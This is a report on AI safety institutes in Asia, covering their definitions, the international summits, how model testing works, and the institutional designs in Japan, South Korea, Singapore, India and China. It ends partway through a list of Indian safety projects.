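# AI safety institutes and their networks in Asia: organisation, funding and cooperation

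## What an AI safety institute is and which Asian bodies count as one

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests AI systems, researches their risks and advises government, usually without power to regulate. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan, Singapore and South Korea had their own within about a year, India announced one in January 2025, and a coalition of Chinese institutions presents itself abroad as China's counterpart. In October 2025 the leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed to form the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI Safe). These bodies differ considerably in size, legal standing and daily work, so it helps to define them by what they do rather than by name.

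### What an institute does

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), identifies the traits that the British, American and Japanese institutes share. They are technical government institutions with no regulatory powers, and their mandate covers the safety of advanced AI rather than all AI matters in the country. Their work centres on evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) adds that the institutes test systems before or alongside their release.

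Besides running tests, an institute does research (mostly on how to test better), writes guidance for companies and ministries, and exchanges methods with its counterparts abroad. The Japanese institute is an example of the last two. Japan's Cabinet Office lists two guides among the institute's main results, one on evaluating AI safety and one on red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. The Japanese journalist Akinai (春夏冬, 2026) reported in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* that about thirty Japanese and Korean researchers and engineers held the two institutes' first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026.

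The mix of work varies between institutes. Japan AISI's January 2026 overview, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI)概要と2024-25成果*, lists the institute's roles: supporting the government, acting as the country's hub for AI safety and working with research institutions. Its support for the government includes developing test methods and criteria. An institute that mostly writes methods for others to use still fits the definition, even if it does little testing of unreleased models itself.

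An AI safety institute is easy to confuse with a regulator, which can forbid, fine or approve. *Post Election Japan*, published by the legal news service JD Supra, points out that the Japanese institute does none of these things. Its findings bind nobody unless a ministry or a customer chooses to act on them. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which works with the institutes as a peer and also enforces the EU's AI Act. India's official wording makes its institute sound like a regulator too. IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, makes the institute responsible for ensuring that AI in the country is safe, secure and trustworthy, but the means it lists are technical tools, guidelines, frameworks, commitments and standards. Because the institute is responsible for safety but can only advise, it may be blamed for failures it could not have stopped.

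A standards body gets companies and experts to agree on common specifications and seldom tests a particular company's model itself. Safety institutes still overlap with standards bodies. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and IAPS reports that some critics think the institutes duplicate existing standards bodies.

AI safety institutes are hardest to distinguish from university laboratories, because the two can have the same people and machines. In Singapore, for example, the government designated an existing university centre as its institute. Their mandates differ, however. A university laboratory chooses its own questions and publishes for other researchers, while an institute works on questions that a government needs answered and can convene companies and foreign officials on the state's behalf.

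### Bletchley and Seoul

Before November 2023, companies normally briefed officials on the risks of their own models. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, trace the change to the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that month at Bletchley Park, where the companies present committed to independent testing of their latest models. To do this testing, Britain turned a taskforce it had founded that April into the first AI safety institute. The United States announced its own the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024.

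At the second summit, hosted by South Korea and Britain in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to have their institutes work together. According to Mohanty and Bharadwaj, its purposes were to develop best practices, share testing resources, exchange findings and monitor harms and incidents. Japan, South Korea and Singapore were the Asian signatories. India, Indonesia and the Philippines joined only a broader ministerial statement. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded that November, grew out of the statement of intent, but its members are not the same as the signatories. Germany and Italy signed but have no seats of their own in the Network, while Kenya has a seat but did not sign.

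The British and American institutes that served as the founding models have since changed their names and priorities. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two shifts of mandate in fifteen months, away from broad AI safety and towards national security. The American body changed its name in June 2025 and again in October 2026, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's page on the center, it leads evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assesses the systems of adversary states, and guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An Asian government that cooperates with Washington on testing would therefore be working with a body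 that also has this last task. The Network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Testing is what survived all the renaming, which is a good reason for a newcomer to build around it.

### What a test involves

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can help an untrained person break into a company's computers. The tester picks or writes a set of tasks as a proxy for this ability, runs the model on each under fixed settings, and scores the outputs by a rule chosen beforehand. The result is usually a rate, such as 50 tasks solved out of 100. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of a success rate *p* over *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 5 percentage points here. A score of 55 out of 100 would therefore not establish that a second model is better.

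Most of the difficulty in testing a model lies in the settings. The Network finished its first guidance document for outside evaluators in 2026, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it. Under this guidance, evaluators should define the objective before choosing a benchmark (a standard set of tasks), keep the settings and scoring criteria comparable between tests, and keep logs good enough to find their own bugs. They should also work at "elicitation", or getting the model to perform as well as it can. A clumsy prompt or a missing tool lowers the score without lowering the danger, because a determined misuser will find a better prompt. A government therefore learns more from a test that finds a dangerous ability than from one that doesn't.

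*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) describes red teaming as people actively searching for vulnerabilities and opportunities for misuse, whereas an evaluation assesses capabilities, vulnerabilities and potential impacts. A red team can find a vulnerability that no benchmark covers, but it is much worse at showing how often ordinary users will encounter it.

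Test results also depend on whether the tester examines a model alone or the whole system built around it. A bank's chatbot, for example, combines a model with the bank's documents, some filters and perhaps permission to change a customer's account, and any of these additions can fail even when the model passes. The Singapore institute has written for the Network on how to test whole systems, including how to build realistic test environments and representative data, and how to choose measures that capture how a system reached a result as well as the result. Such tests require knowledge of banks and hospitals as much as knowledge of machine learning.

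How much a tester can learn about a model depends on their access to it. A tester with an ordinary customer account can start as soon as the model is released, but has to work through the company's filters and can't be sure the model will stay the same from one week to the next. Early access lets the tester report before release, and is most useful when the developer also switches off the filters and allows thousands of runs. The deepest access is to the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because the tester can then run and alter the model on their own machines. Anyone with enough computing power has this access to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download. The American center was able to assess GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai published the model's weights in June 2026.

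Testing a closed model requires the developer's consent. According to *Signals in the Noise*, the leading companies trust the British institute enough to let it test models before release, which no other independent body has achieved. The companies grant this access voluntarily, since Britain had no law requiring such tests as of early 2026. Singapore signed a memorandum of understanding in October 2026 under which the American developer Anthropic pledged technical exchanges to evaluate its models, as Koh (2026) reported in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety and security*. IAPS notes the criticism that closeness to industry, however productive, may compromise the institutes' impartiality. The criticism seems fair, because an institute that needs a company's permission for future tests has a reason to avoid offending it.

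### Why language and local use matter

A test result from London or Washington may not hold in Jakarta or Dhaka. Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that systems trained on data from Western settings often fail to account for local conditions, infrastructure and cultural practices. They offer a general argument rather than test results, but safety tests could fail to carry over in several ways. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language that its safety training barely covered. Translation can make a test question easier or harder. Testers often use a second AI model to score the answers, and that model may also perform poorly in Khmer or Sinhala.

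Japan has decided that AI safety tests in English are inadequate for its needs. In May 2026 the director of Japan's AI safety institute, Akiko Murakami (村上, 2026), presented *JAI-Trust*, a project to build a benchmark for the safety and security of generative AI in Japan.

Local use raises a second problem. Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, points out that assessing an AI system's risks takes evidence both from the supplier that builds it and from the bank, hospital or ministry that uses it. A foreign institute can examine the supplier's evidence but has little hope of seeing the user's. Studying local use is therefore probably the best opportunity for a state with few specialists. Such a state will not test for cyberattack risks better than the British institute, but it has speakers of its own languages and can ask its own hospitals for their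 records.

### ASEAN

Many of the states in that position belong to ASEAN, whose eleven members are Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Vietnam. The members range from one of the richest countries in the world to some of the poorest in Asia. ASEAN decides by consultation and consensus, so one determined member can hold up a decision, and it has no equivalent of the European Commission to enforce what the members agree. Its secretariat in Jakarta is small and will probably stay that way, because every member contributes the same amount and the budget cannot easily exceed what the poorest are willing to pay. A regional scheme for AI testing therefore depends on what national governments put into it. Singapore is the only ASEAN member that belongs to the International Network.

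### The Asian bodies in December 2026

The first five rows of the table show bodies that their governments or founders present as AI safety institutes or equivalents. The last three show offices that do some of the same work under another name. The membership column follows the list the British institute published in July 2026.

| Body | Founding date | Host body | Legal basis | In the International Network? |
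|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Prime minister's instruction; national innovation strategy of 2024 | Yes |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Government decision; AI Basic Act since January 2026 | Yes |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 (as the Digital Trust Centre, June 2022) | Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | Yes |
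| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission | Government programme | No |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | None; a coalition of existing institutions | Agreement among its members | No |
| Taiwan: AI Evaluation Center | December 2023 | Ministry of Digital Affairs | Ministry programme | No |
| Hong Kong: Digital Policy Office | July 2024 | Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau | Government department | No |
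| Malaysia: National AI Office | December 2024 | Ministry of Digital | Government decision | No |

Governments announce, name and open these bodies on different days, so the dates given for them can differ. Japan's Cabinet Office, for example, dates the American institute to February 2024, three months after its announcement.

Korea's institute has the strongest legal basis of those in the table. The country's AI Basic Act provides for a safety research institute under the science minister, though the institute had been running for more than a year when the Act took effect. Japan's institute is based on policy documents. Japan AISI (2026) cites the Integrated Innovation Strategy 2024, which designates the institute as the country's central institution for AI safety. A later cabinet could change such a strategy far more easily than a statute.

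India's row is the most open to dispute. IndiaAI says on its own page that the institute "has been established", and in February 2026 the Indian government's press office, PIB, listed it among the country's new AI institutions. But an opinion piece published on 1 October 2026 was headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Both can be right, depending on the definition. The piece describes institutes as organisations that test AI models for risk and develop the science of measuring them. The official mandate covers research on Indian tools and benchmarks, frameworks, training and preparedness for future systems, with partner institutions doing the technical work. It does not mention testing the leading models before release. By the functional definition used here, India has a research programme that could become an institute once it regularly publishes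 evaluations.

Several Chinese bodies could count as the country's AI safety institute. The association in the table represents a group of them abroad. One member, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, uses the abbreviation Beijing-AISI. Its head, Zeng Yi, co-led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* with colleagues from Renmin University and Cambridge. Other bodies, chiefly the Cyberspace Administration of China, issue binding rules on AI services.

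The bodies in the last three rows each do part of an institute's work. Taiwan's center tests AI products, Hong Kong's office writes guidance, and Malaysia's office coordinates national policy. Taiwan's center comes closest to meeting the definition.

### What a founding government has to decide

A government setting up an AI safety institute from scratch faces five decisions, and their order matters because each one limits the next. The first is the institute's form, which can be an office inside a ministry or agency, a unit in a research institute or university, or a small hub that hands work to others. Resources come second because the form largely determines what the institute can pay and whom it can hire. The budget should cover computing power as well as salaries.

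Writing for the Network about how to work with limited means, France's institute recommends choosing tests only after identifying the decision they will inform, who will make it, and which result would change what they do next. Light tests come first, and deeper ones follow only where the light ones detect something. On this advice, an institute would do better to start by helping a health ministry that is about to buy a diagnostic chatbot than by trying to understand frontier models in general.

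Finding partners comes fourth, because foreign institutes and AI companies will want to know what a newcomer can contribute. A tested method in a language they cannot cover is a better contribution than a signed memorandum. The government should decide how to measure success before the first results appear. An institute without regulatory powers has no fines or approvals to count, so it will be tempted to count workshops and agreements. The useful measure is whether any developer, hospital or ministry did something differently because of a test.

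## A government office or a research institute: the Japanese and Korean designs

A government founding an AI safety institute must first decide where in the state to place it and what to base its authority on. Japan placed its institute in a government agency, has twelve ministries and agencies steer it, and defines its mandate in policy documents. South Korea placed its institute in a research laboratory under a single ministry and later provided for it in an article of a statute. The two institutes opened nine months apart with much the same purpose, so they offer about as fair a comparison of the two designs as can be found in Asia.

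### A secretariat shared by twelve ministries

The Japanese institute's staff work in a secretariat inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. In slides from July 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists the participating ministries and agencies, which range from health and agriculture to defence and the police. Five related organisations also take part: the IPA, the research institute RIKEN, and the national institutes for informatics, communications technology and industrial science.

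The ministries agree on government AI safety policy in a council led by the Cabinet Office, then give the institute its directions. A steering committee under the institute's director turns these into projects, and the institute reports its plans and results back to the council. Some projects go to the secretariat's own teams, and others go to working groups, where companies supply the cases and ministries sit as observers. The projects usually produce non-binding guides, which the institute publishes.

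Since March 2025, more than thirty organisations have joined a working group that tries out safety evaluation in business. It has subgroups for healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (checking a product against a standard). Each picks real uses of AI and tries evaluation methods on them, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). A health ministry worried about diagnostic software would probably get its guide this way, after hospitals and suppliers had chosen which uses to test.

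The institute's main outputs are its guides on evaluation and red teaming. The *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* covers what a tester should look at in an AI system, and the institute extended it in March 2025 to systems that handle images and sound as well as text. The institute tried the method in its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* on a prototype and then added detailed procedures to the guide.

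Companies still had trouble applying the guides, because turning general advice into test questions and data takes specialist knowledge. In September 2025 the institute therefore released a free testing tool with its source code and data. A month later it gathered about ten companies to compare the tool with their own problems. In a state with few specialists, companies will be short of them too and may get little out of a guide that comes without a tool.

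The rest of the catalogue includes guides on data quality, responding to AI incidents and the duties of a company's chief AI officer. The institute and the economy ministry jointly run the study group that updates the *AI Guidelines for Business*, the government's unified guidance for companies that develop, supply or use AI. Because two ministries issue them, these guidelines probably carry more weight than anything the institute publishes alone. The institute's technical papers can also gain official standing through a ministry. For example, the internal affairs ministry used the institute's survey of known attacks on AI systems as reference material for an AI security subcommittee.

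In its status report, the institute describes itself as a "virtual organization" whose members have different information rules and computer environments, and says its layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly and flexibly. This complaint deserves some weight because government bodies rarely publish criticism of their own chain of command.

### What the Basic Plans changed

Japan's AI Act of 2025 does little to settle the institute's position. The Cabinet Office's text, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律*, has four chapters, on general provisions, basic measures, the Basic Plan and the AI Strategic Headquarters, and none is about the institute. The institute's newer tasks come from the Basic Plan, which the Cabinet adopts under Article 18. In the first plan, dated 23 December 2025, the Cabinet called for fundamentally strengthening the institute, with more staff, technical evaluation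 of AI models and a better understanding of the risks AI actually poses.

Less than seven months later the Cabinet adopted a second plan. The June draft, Japan's Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), attributes the hurry to AI agents, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves, and to the prospect that such agents will mount cyberattacks without human help. The draft widens the institute's work in several directions:

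- evaluating high-performance models, with the aim of deterring threats to national security
- assessing how capable models are in cybersecurity
- collecting and sharing information on vulnerabilities and incidents from around the world
- writing guidelines that cover agents, and helping to form international standards.

The Cabinet approved the plan on 14 July 2026. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) confirms the emphasis on evaluating models and keeps two of the draft's provisions that matter for the institute's authority. The institute is to share information in a crisis, and the government is to create mechanisms that turn evaluation results into changes in policy, rules and administration. Ministries will still be able to ignore awkward findings, since the institute gains no power to order anything, but some official should at least be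 responsible for asking what follows from a test.

The institute seems to have reorganised around the new work. In March 2026 it had six teams, for strategy, frameworks, technology, security, standards and utilisation. Its July chart shows three, one of them for evaluation and research. Much of the testing was still only planned in the spring. In its status report the institute said it would start building an environment for third-party evaluation and later use it to study the misuse of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. It also intends to give technical support to government investigations under Article 16 of the AI Act, which deal with harms such as deepfakes and copyright infringement.

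The government intends to update the plan every year, so Japan can expand or shrink the mandate about as fast as the technology changes, without a new law.

### A laboratory under one ministry

The Korean government studied the earlier institutes before it chose a form for its own. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* reported in October 2024 that officials had visited Britain, the United States and Japan, and that an advisory stage and a preparatory stage had followed. The government chose the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded laboratory, to host the new institute, which opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul.

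The Korea AI Safety Institute has three main sections, according to its *Organization* page. The policy section also handles foreign partners and national security risks. The framework section classifies risks, develops the evaluation framework, builds the test infrastructure and runs the tests, while the research section plans and carries out more basic work. In *AI Safety Assessment*, the institute gives examples of risks it considers serious enough to manage nationally, such as models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight.

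One director is thus responsible for everything from identifying a risk to testing for it. The institute explains in *AI Safety Policy* that its policy staff work with the safety and trust subcommittee of the presidential AI committee. It also offers a consulting service on AI safety.

Outsiders have had trouble judging the Korean institute's results. It tested Korean and foreign models, including open-source ones, but kept the findings closed from its launch until June 2026, when it decided to publish them step by step, as Lee Na-yeon (이, 2026) reported in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*. Japan, by contrast, has published many guides but little testing of leading models. The Korean journalist Jeong Hyeon-jeong (정, 2026) visited the Korean institute in October 2026 for *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* and described it as still building the national evaluation system.

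An industry consortium is meant to widen the institute's reach. At the opening, 24 companies, universities and research bodies signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. The announced aims included joint research and the development of technology and talent in AI safety. Such a memorandum is normally not legally binding, and the institute doesn't gain a right to examine anyone's model. Presumably, the institute can ask these organisations for cases, data and specialists, and the companies learn early what the state's testers are worried about.

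### Article 12 and the ministry's powers

The institute's legal basis is Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, summarises the article as charging the institute with analysing risks, developing standards and technologies for evaluating safety, and cooperating with other countries. An enforcement decree sets out the details of the institute's designation and operation. The science ministry put a draft of the decree out for comment in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology opened consultation*.

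None of those tasks includes compelling companies to act, a power the science ministry holds. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* sets out the sequence under Articles 40 and 43. If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand data, inspect a company's premises and examine its records. If it confirms the breach, it can order the company to stop and correct it, and a company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars). Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) notes that refusing an inspection can also lead to a fine. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year before it fines anyone.

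Article 32 is likely to involve the institute in enforcement. Companies that operate the largest AI systems must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and submit their findings to the ministry. The ministry's draft decree set the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026). Someone must assess the findings, and the institute is the obvious candidate. Its researchers could then be judging a company's safety report while also asking that company for early access to a model.

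ITIF would change the division of labour. It argues that the computing power behind a model predicts risk poorly, and that the National Assembly should drop the threshold and amend Article 12 to let the institute evaluate systems after deployment. The institute would test systems in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish its findings. ITIF proposes this even though it otherwise wants the Act to demand less of companies. The proposal addresses a weakness of testing at release, which can't show how a system behaves after two years in a hospital. The amendment might change little for models that anyone can buy or download, because the institute already tests some of these. Explicit legal authority would matter more where testers need the hospital's own records, and the amendment would have to cover those records explicitly.

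### How the two designs compare

Japan and Korea set up their institutes without waiting for a law. Japan had its institute within four months of the Bletchley summit, and Korea opened its own six months after the Seoul summit. The OECD (2026) dates the first version of Korea's AI law to July 2020, four and a half years before the Assembly passed it. Waiting for Article 12 of that law to take effect would have delayed the Korean institute's opening by about fourteen months. Both institutes could open quickly because their host bodies already had payrolls, offices and the legal standing to sign contracts.

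The laboratory has the advantage in recruiting technical staff, at least in principle. ETRI routinely hires researchers, whereas the Japanese institute reports that limits on the treatment of civil servants make recruitment harder in a country already short of AI specialists. Japan partly compensates by drawing on researchers at RIKEN and its other partners, but they have their own employers and priorities. Korea's advantage may be modest, since its institute's director was already pointing to the limits of his workforce at the opening ceremony, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*.

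An institute inside a laboratory also depends on the laboratory's priorities. In September 2026, ETRI's new president, Park Se-woong, announced that it would rely less on commissioned government projects and concentrate on research that the nation needs, with AI and digital transformation at the centre, as Song Yun-seop (송, 2026) reported in *박세웅 ETRI 원장 "AI 기반 국가임무 중심 연구기관으로 대전환*. Safety testing fits that description well enough, but so do many projects with better export prospects. A government that sets up its institute in a laboratory would be wise to protect the institute's staff and equipment in writing.

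Neither country's institute is very independent. Korea's science ministry both promotes the AI industry and enforces the rules on it. According to Lee, Korean lawmakers boast that 80 to 90 per cent of the Act is about promotion. Some of the ministries that steer Japan's institute, such as defence, have their own plans for using AI. The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo. She presumably knows what companies need from a test, but she also helps to run one of the companies the guides address. A part-time director from industry may be the best a small country can get, but the country should then have a rule on which decisions the director stays out of.

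In practice, an institute is independent if it can publish a result that embarrasses its ministry or a large domestic company. The Korean institute kept its results closed for its first year and a half, which is a poor sign, but its change of policy is encouraging. Independence will matter more if Korea pursues an idea that Kim Dong-won (김, 2026) described in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*. The United States and China may be unable to inspect each other's systems directly, so a third country or an international body could do it for them, and Korea would like to be that country. Beijing would have doubts about a tester that belongs to an American ally and sits under a ministry that promotes its own country's AI companies.

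Korea's institute has survived a change of government in unusually difficult circumstances. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law within a week of its opening. The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act that same month with support from both main parties (Choi, *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*). Yoon's impeachment and the 2025 election then brought the opposition to power. Kim Myung-joo was still the institute's director in September 2026, and Article 12 remained in the Act after two rounds of amendments, according to the contents list published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026).

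The change of president came months before Article 12 took effect, so the institute did not yet have that article's protection. The pending law may have helped, as may both parties' support for an institute. A clause in a law doesn't guarantee that a body will exist: Article 11 of the same Act provides for an AI Policy Center, but Lee found in July 2026 that the government had yet to address setting it up. Japan's institute, without such a clause, has outlasted two prime ministers, Fumio Kishida and Shigeru Ishiba, and gained tasks under their successor. All three came from the same party, though, so this was a milder test than Korea's change of president.

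A statute probably helps most against gradual neglect, because a government that wants to close the institute or deprive it of work has to explain itself to the legislature. The statute is worth having, but it can wait until the second or third year.

The risk of conflicting instructions is greater in Japan. The economy ministry may want a guide that companies will readily adopt, while the security agencies may want secret tests of cyberattack skills, and a small secretariat can't prioritise both. The council exists to settle such conflicts, but this causes the delays that the institute complains about. Korea's institute has a simpler structure, with one parent ministry, but it also works with the presidential committee and is housed in a laboratory with its own management. Other Korean authorities also act on AI. For example, the privacy commission announced a suspension of new downloads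 of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in February 2025.

A state with few specialists would do better on most of these counts with the Korean design, provided that it has a laboratory good enough to host the institute, which many states lack. If the country's best technical people work for a cybersecurity agency, the institute should go there, and the government can adopt Japan's working groups without its council of twelve ministries.

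### Whether the institute should have powers of its own

Kim Myung-joo promised at the opening that his institute would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency". A company that shows a fault to a regulator may be giving it evidence for a fine, so it has reason to show as little as the law allows. If the tester can't punish it, the company risks less by disclosing the fault early, while it is still cheap to fix.

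Both countries offer some support for this view. The 24 organisations in Korea and at least 30 in Japan had no legal duty to join, but did. The companies in the Japanese task force discussed where the institute's tool failed to match their own problems, and Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with the Japanese institute in October 2025. But nearly all of this cooperation is on methods and guides, which requires companies to give up little. It doesn't show that the same companies would hand over an unreleased model, or that they would have stayed away from a body with powers.

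The objection to voluntary cooperation is that companies can refuse, and will be most tempted to when a test could do them real damage. The evidence for this is indirect. In its March 2026 report, the Japanese institute observed that its British and American counterparts evaluate models together with private companies, and concluded that Japan "also needs to explore cooperation" of this kind. Two years of good relations with industry had evidently not been enough to bring it about. But the British institute can't compel access either, and the leading companies still let it test models before release, so the lack of powers can't fully explain Japan's position. Companies probably also consider whether the testers are good enough to tell them something new and can keep information confidential.

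Powers on the Korean scale would not change much either, because a large developer that disliked an inspection could easily afford the fine. The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is 35 million euros, roughly two thousand times Korea's. Lee therefore recommends higher penalties, phased in over time. A small country could set a higher fine, but it would have to be ready for the developer to withdraw from its market.

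Separating the tester from the enforcer, as Korea does, is a reasonable compromise, but it works only if companies know in advance what information the two will share. If every result goes straight to the ministry that issues the fines, companies will treat the institute as a regulator, whatever its official status. Japan faces a similar problem now that its government wants to use test results in making rules. One solution is to publish a short list of findings that the institute must always report, such as a model giving serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and to let it discuss ordinary faults with the developer first.

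The Korean Act also includes an incentive that does not rely on fines. Article 35 encourages companies to assess how high-impact AI affects people's basic rights. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, government agencies buying high-impact AI are to give priority to products that have been assessed in this way. A small state could apply the same idea to safety tests. A supplier that wanted to sell a diagnostic system to the health ministry, for example, would first let the institute examine the system and the records from a trial in a local hospital. This would give the institute access to systems its own government is about to use, though not to unreleased frontier models.

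## Spreading the work across existing institutions: Singapore, India and China

Japan and South Korea housed their institutes in existing bodies, but each set up a new unit with its own director and teams. Singapore, India and China relied more on existing institutions. Singapore gave a university centre a second title, India assigns work to universities and companies from a central office, and China brought eight institutions together under one name, mainly for dealings abroad. All three designs let specialists keep their current jobs, which makes them attractive to a state with few specialists. They also make it harder to tell who is responsible for a test and who can make commitments to a foreign partner.

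### Singapore: one title, two organisations

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital economy and media, made the almost two-year-old Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) the national AI safety institute. NTU Singapore's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024) dates the designation to 22 May 2024, during the Seoul summit. The centre already researched "trust technologies", such as methods for analysing data without exposing the people in it. According to its *About Us*, it also aims to help industry digitalise and to train specialists, and has had a S$50 million public grant since October 2022. The designation added work on AI safety, which the centre initially divided into testing, safe model design and deployment, content assurance (checking where a text or image comes from) and governance.

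In practice, IMDA and the centre share the title of institute. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* describes IMDA as the overall government agency, which develops baseline policy and deals with foreign institutes. The centre leads the technical work, with IMDA as its partner. Formal commitments are made by the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, to which IMDA belongs. The ministry signed for Singapore when the EU's AI Office and the Singapore institute agreed to cooperate in November 2024, according to the European Commission's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024). A foreign partner may therefore discuss methods with a university, policy with IMDA and formal agreements with the ministry. IMDA's place in the ministry and its published role in everything the institute does should limit confusion.

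Singapore's institute has a narrow focus, with most of its testing covering either AI agents or languages and cultures that English-language tests miss. The emphasis on languages suits a country where English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil are all in daily use. The institute has done much of this testing with other institutes, including a study with Korea's on whether agents leak data during routine tasks. It also studies effects on society, such as emotional dependency on AI and "cognitive offloading", the habit of leaving one's thinking to a machine.

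### AI Verify and Moonshot

Singapore launched its AI testing software, AI Verify, in 2022, before it had an AI safety institute. IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* calls it the world's first testing framework and toolkit for AI governance. Companies run the toolkit on their own computers to measure how fairly a model treats different groups, how well its outputs can be explained and how altered inputs affect it. They also answer a checklist about their internal procedures, and the toolkit combines the test results and answers into a report. It was built for conventional models, such as one that scores loan applications, and has no pass mark.

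In June 2023 IMDA released the code and set up the non-profit AI Verify Foundation to develop the tools with their users. Google, IBM and Microsoft were among its first leading members. The second main tool, Moonshot, followed in 2024 and tests large language models, the kind behind chatbots. Testers connect Moonshot to a model and pick benchmarks from its library or add new ones. They can also use it for red teaming. The institute has also used Moonshot in multilingual tests of agents.

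The foundation maintains the tools and supports the companies that use them, the centre does the research, and IMDA connects both to policy. This lets Singapore reach more products than a university centre could by testing them one at a time. The weakness is that companies mostly test themselves. A bank that runs AI Verify chooses the model version and the data, and the state does not confirm the results. Some of the foundation's members also sell the models that people test with Moonshot. Because the code is public, a customer who doubts a result can at least repeat the test, provided the company discloses its settings.

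Another government can download both tools for free, but it would still need people to write test questions in its own languages and judge the answers, which is most of the work.

### India: a hub looking for spokes

Indian industry was wary of an institute at first, although an August 2024 essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) predicted that companies would support one because national testing capacity could help them avoid burdensome regulation. A second Carnegie Endowment essay (2024), published in September, described a fear in industry that the institute would become "another bureaucratic address" for companies to deal with. In December, the government told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, that it had consulted industry, academia, civil society and international organisations on how the institute should operate.

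Participants in a consultation described in Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute* leaned towards a centrally coordinated hub-and-spoke design, in which a central office assigns work to partner institutions. They hoped it would give the regions a voice and bring in people who know farming or health care. Some preferred a consortium of universities, companies and government bodies. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* also favoured hub and spoke, on condition that the spokes included start-ups and civil society organisations as well as universities and large companies.

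India's government organised its AI safety institute on a hub-and-spoke model. The hub is the IndiaAI Mission, which also pays for computing power, training and AI start-ups, so the same office promotes Indian AI and directs the work on its safety. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser describes the institute as "incubated" by the Mission, and says partners join the hub and take up projects under the Mission's Safe and Trusted AI pillar.

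Partners can join by two routes. One is to apply to become part of the institute. On 9 May 2025, IndiaAI invited applications from universities, research bodies, companies, trusts and government agencies, and it later extended the deadline by a month to 9 July. Each successful applicant sets up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell". The hub then assigns work to the cells based on their expertise and what they offered in their applications, and can change the assignments as needs change. According to TICE News' *India Opens Call for Partners to Build Safe & Trusted AI Ecosystem*, a partner provides three technical staff, one of them based at the ministry, and pays half of the cost. It is unclear which institutions have since opened cells.

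The other route is a competition for individual projects. IndiaAI had already chosen eight in a first round before it announced the institute, on subjects that included machine unlearning (making a trained model forget particular data) and tools for auditing algorithms. More than 400 proposals arrived for the second round, and a committee selected five, according to AI Spectrum India's *India selects five nationwide projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI*. The Press Information Bureau (2025) lists these five, which include:

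- a detector for faked voices in real time, at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kharagpur
- a study of gender bias in language models for agriculture, by Digital Futures Lab and Karya
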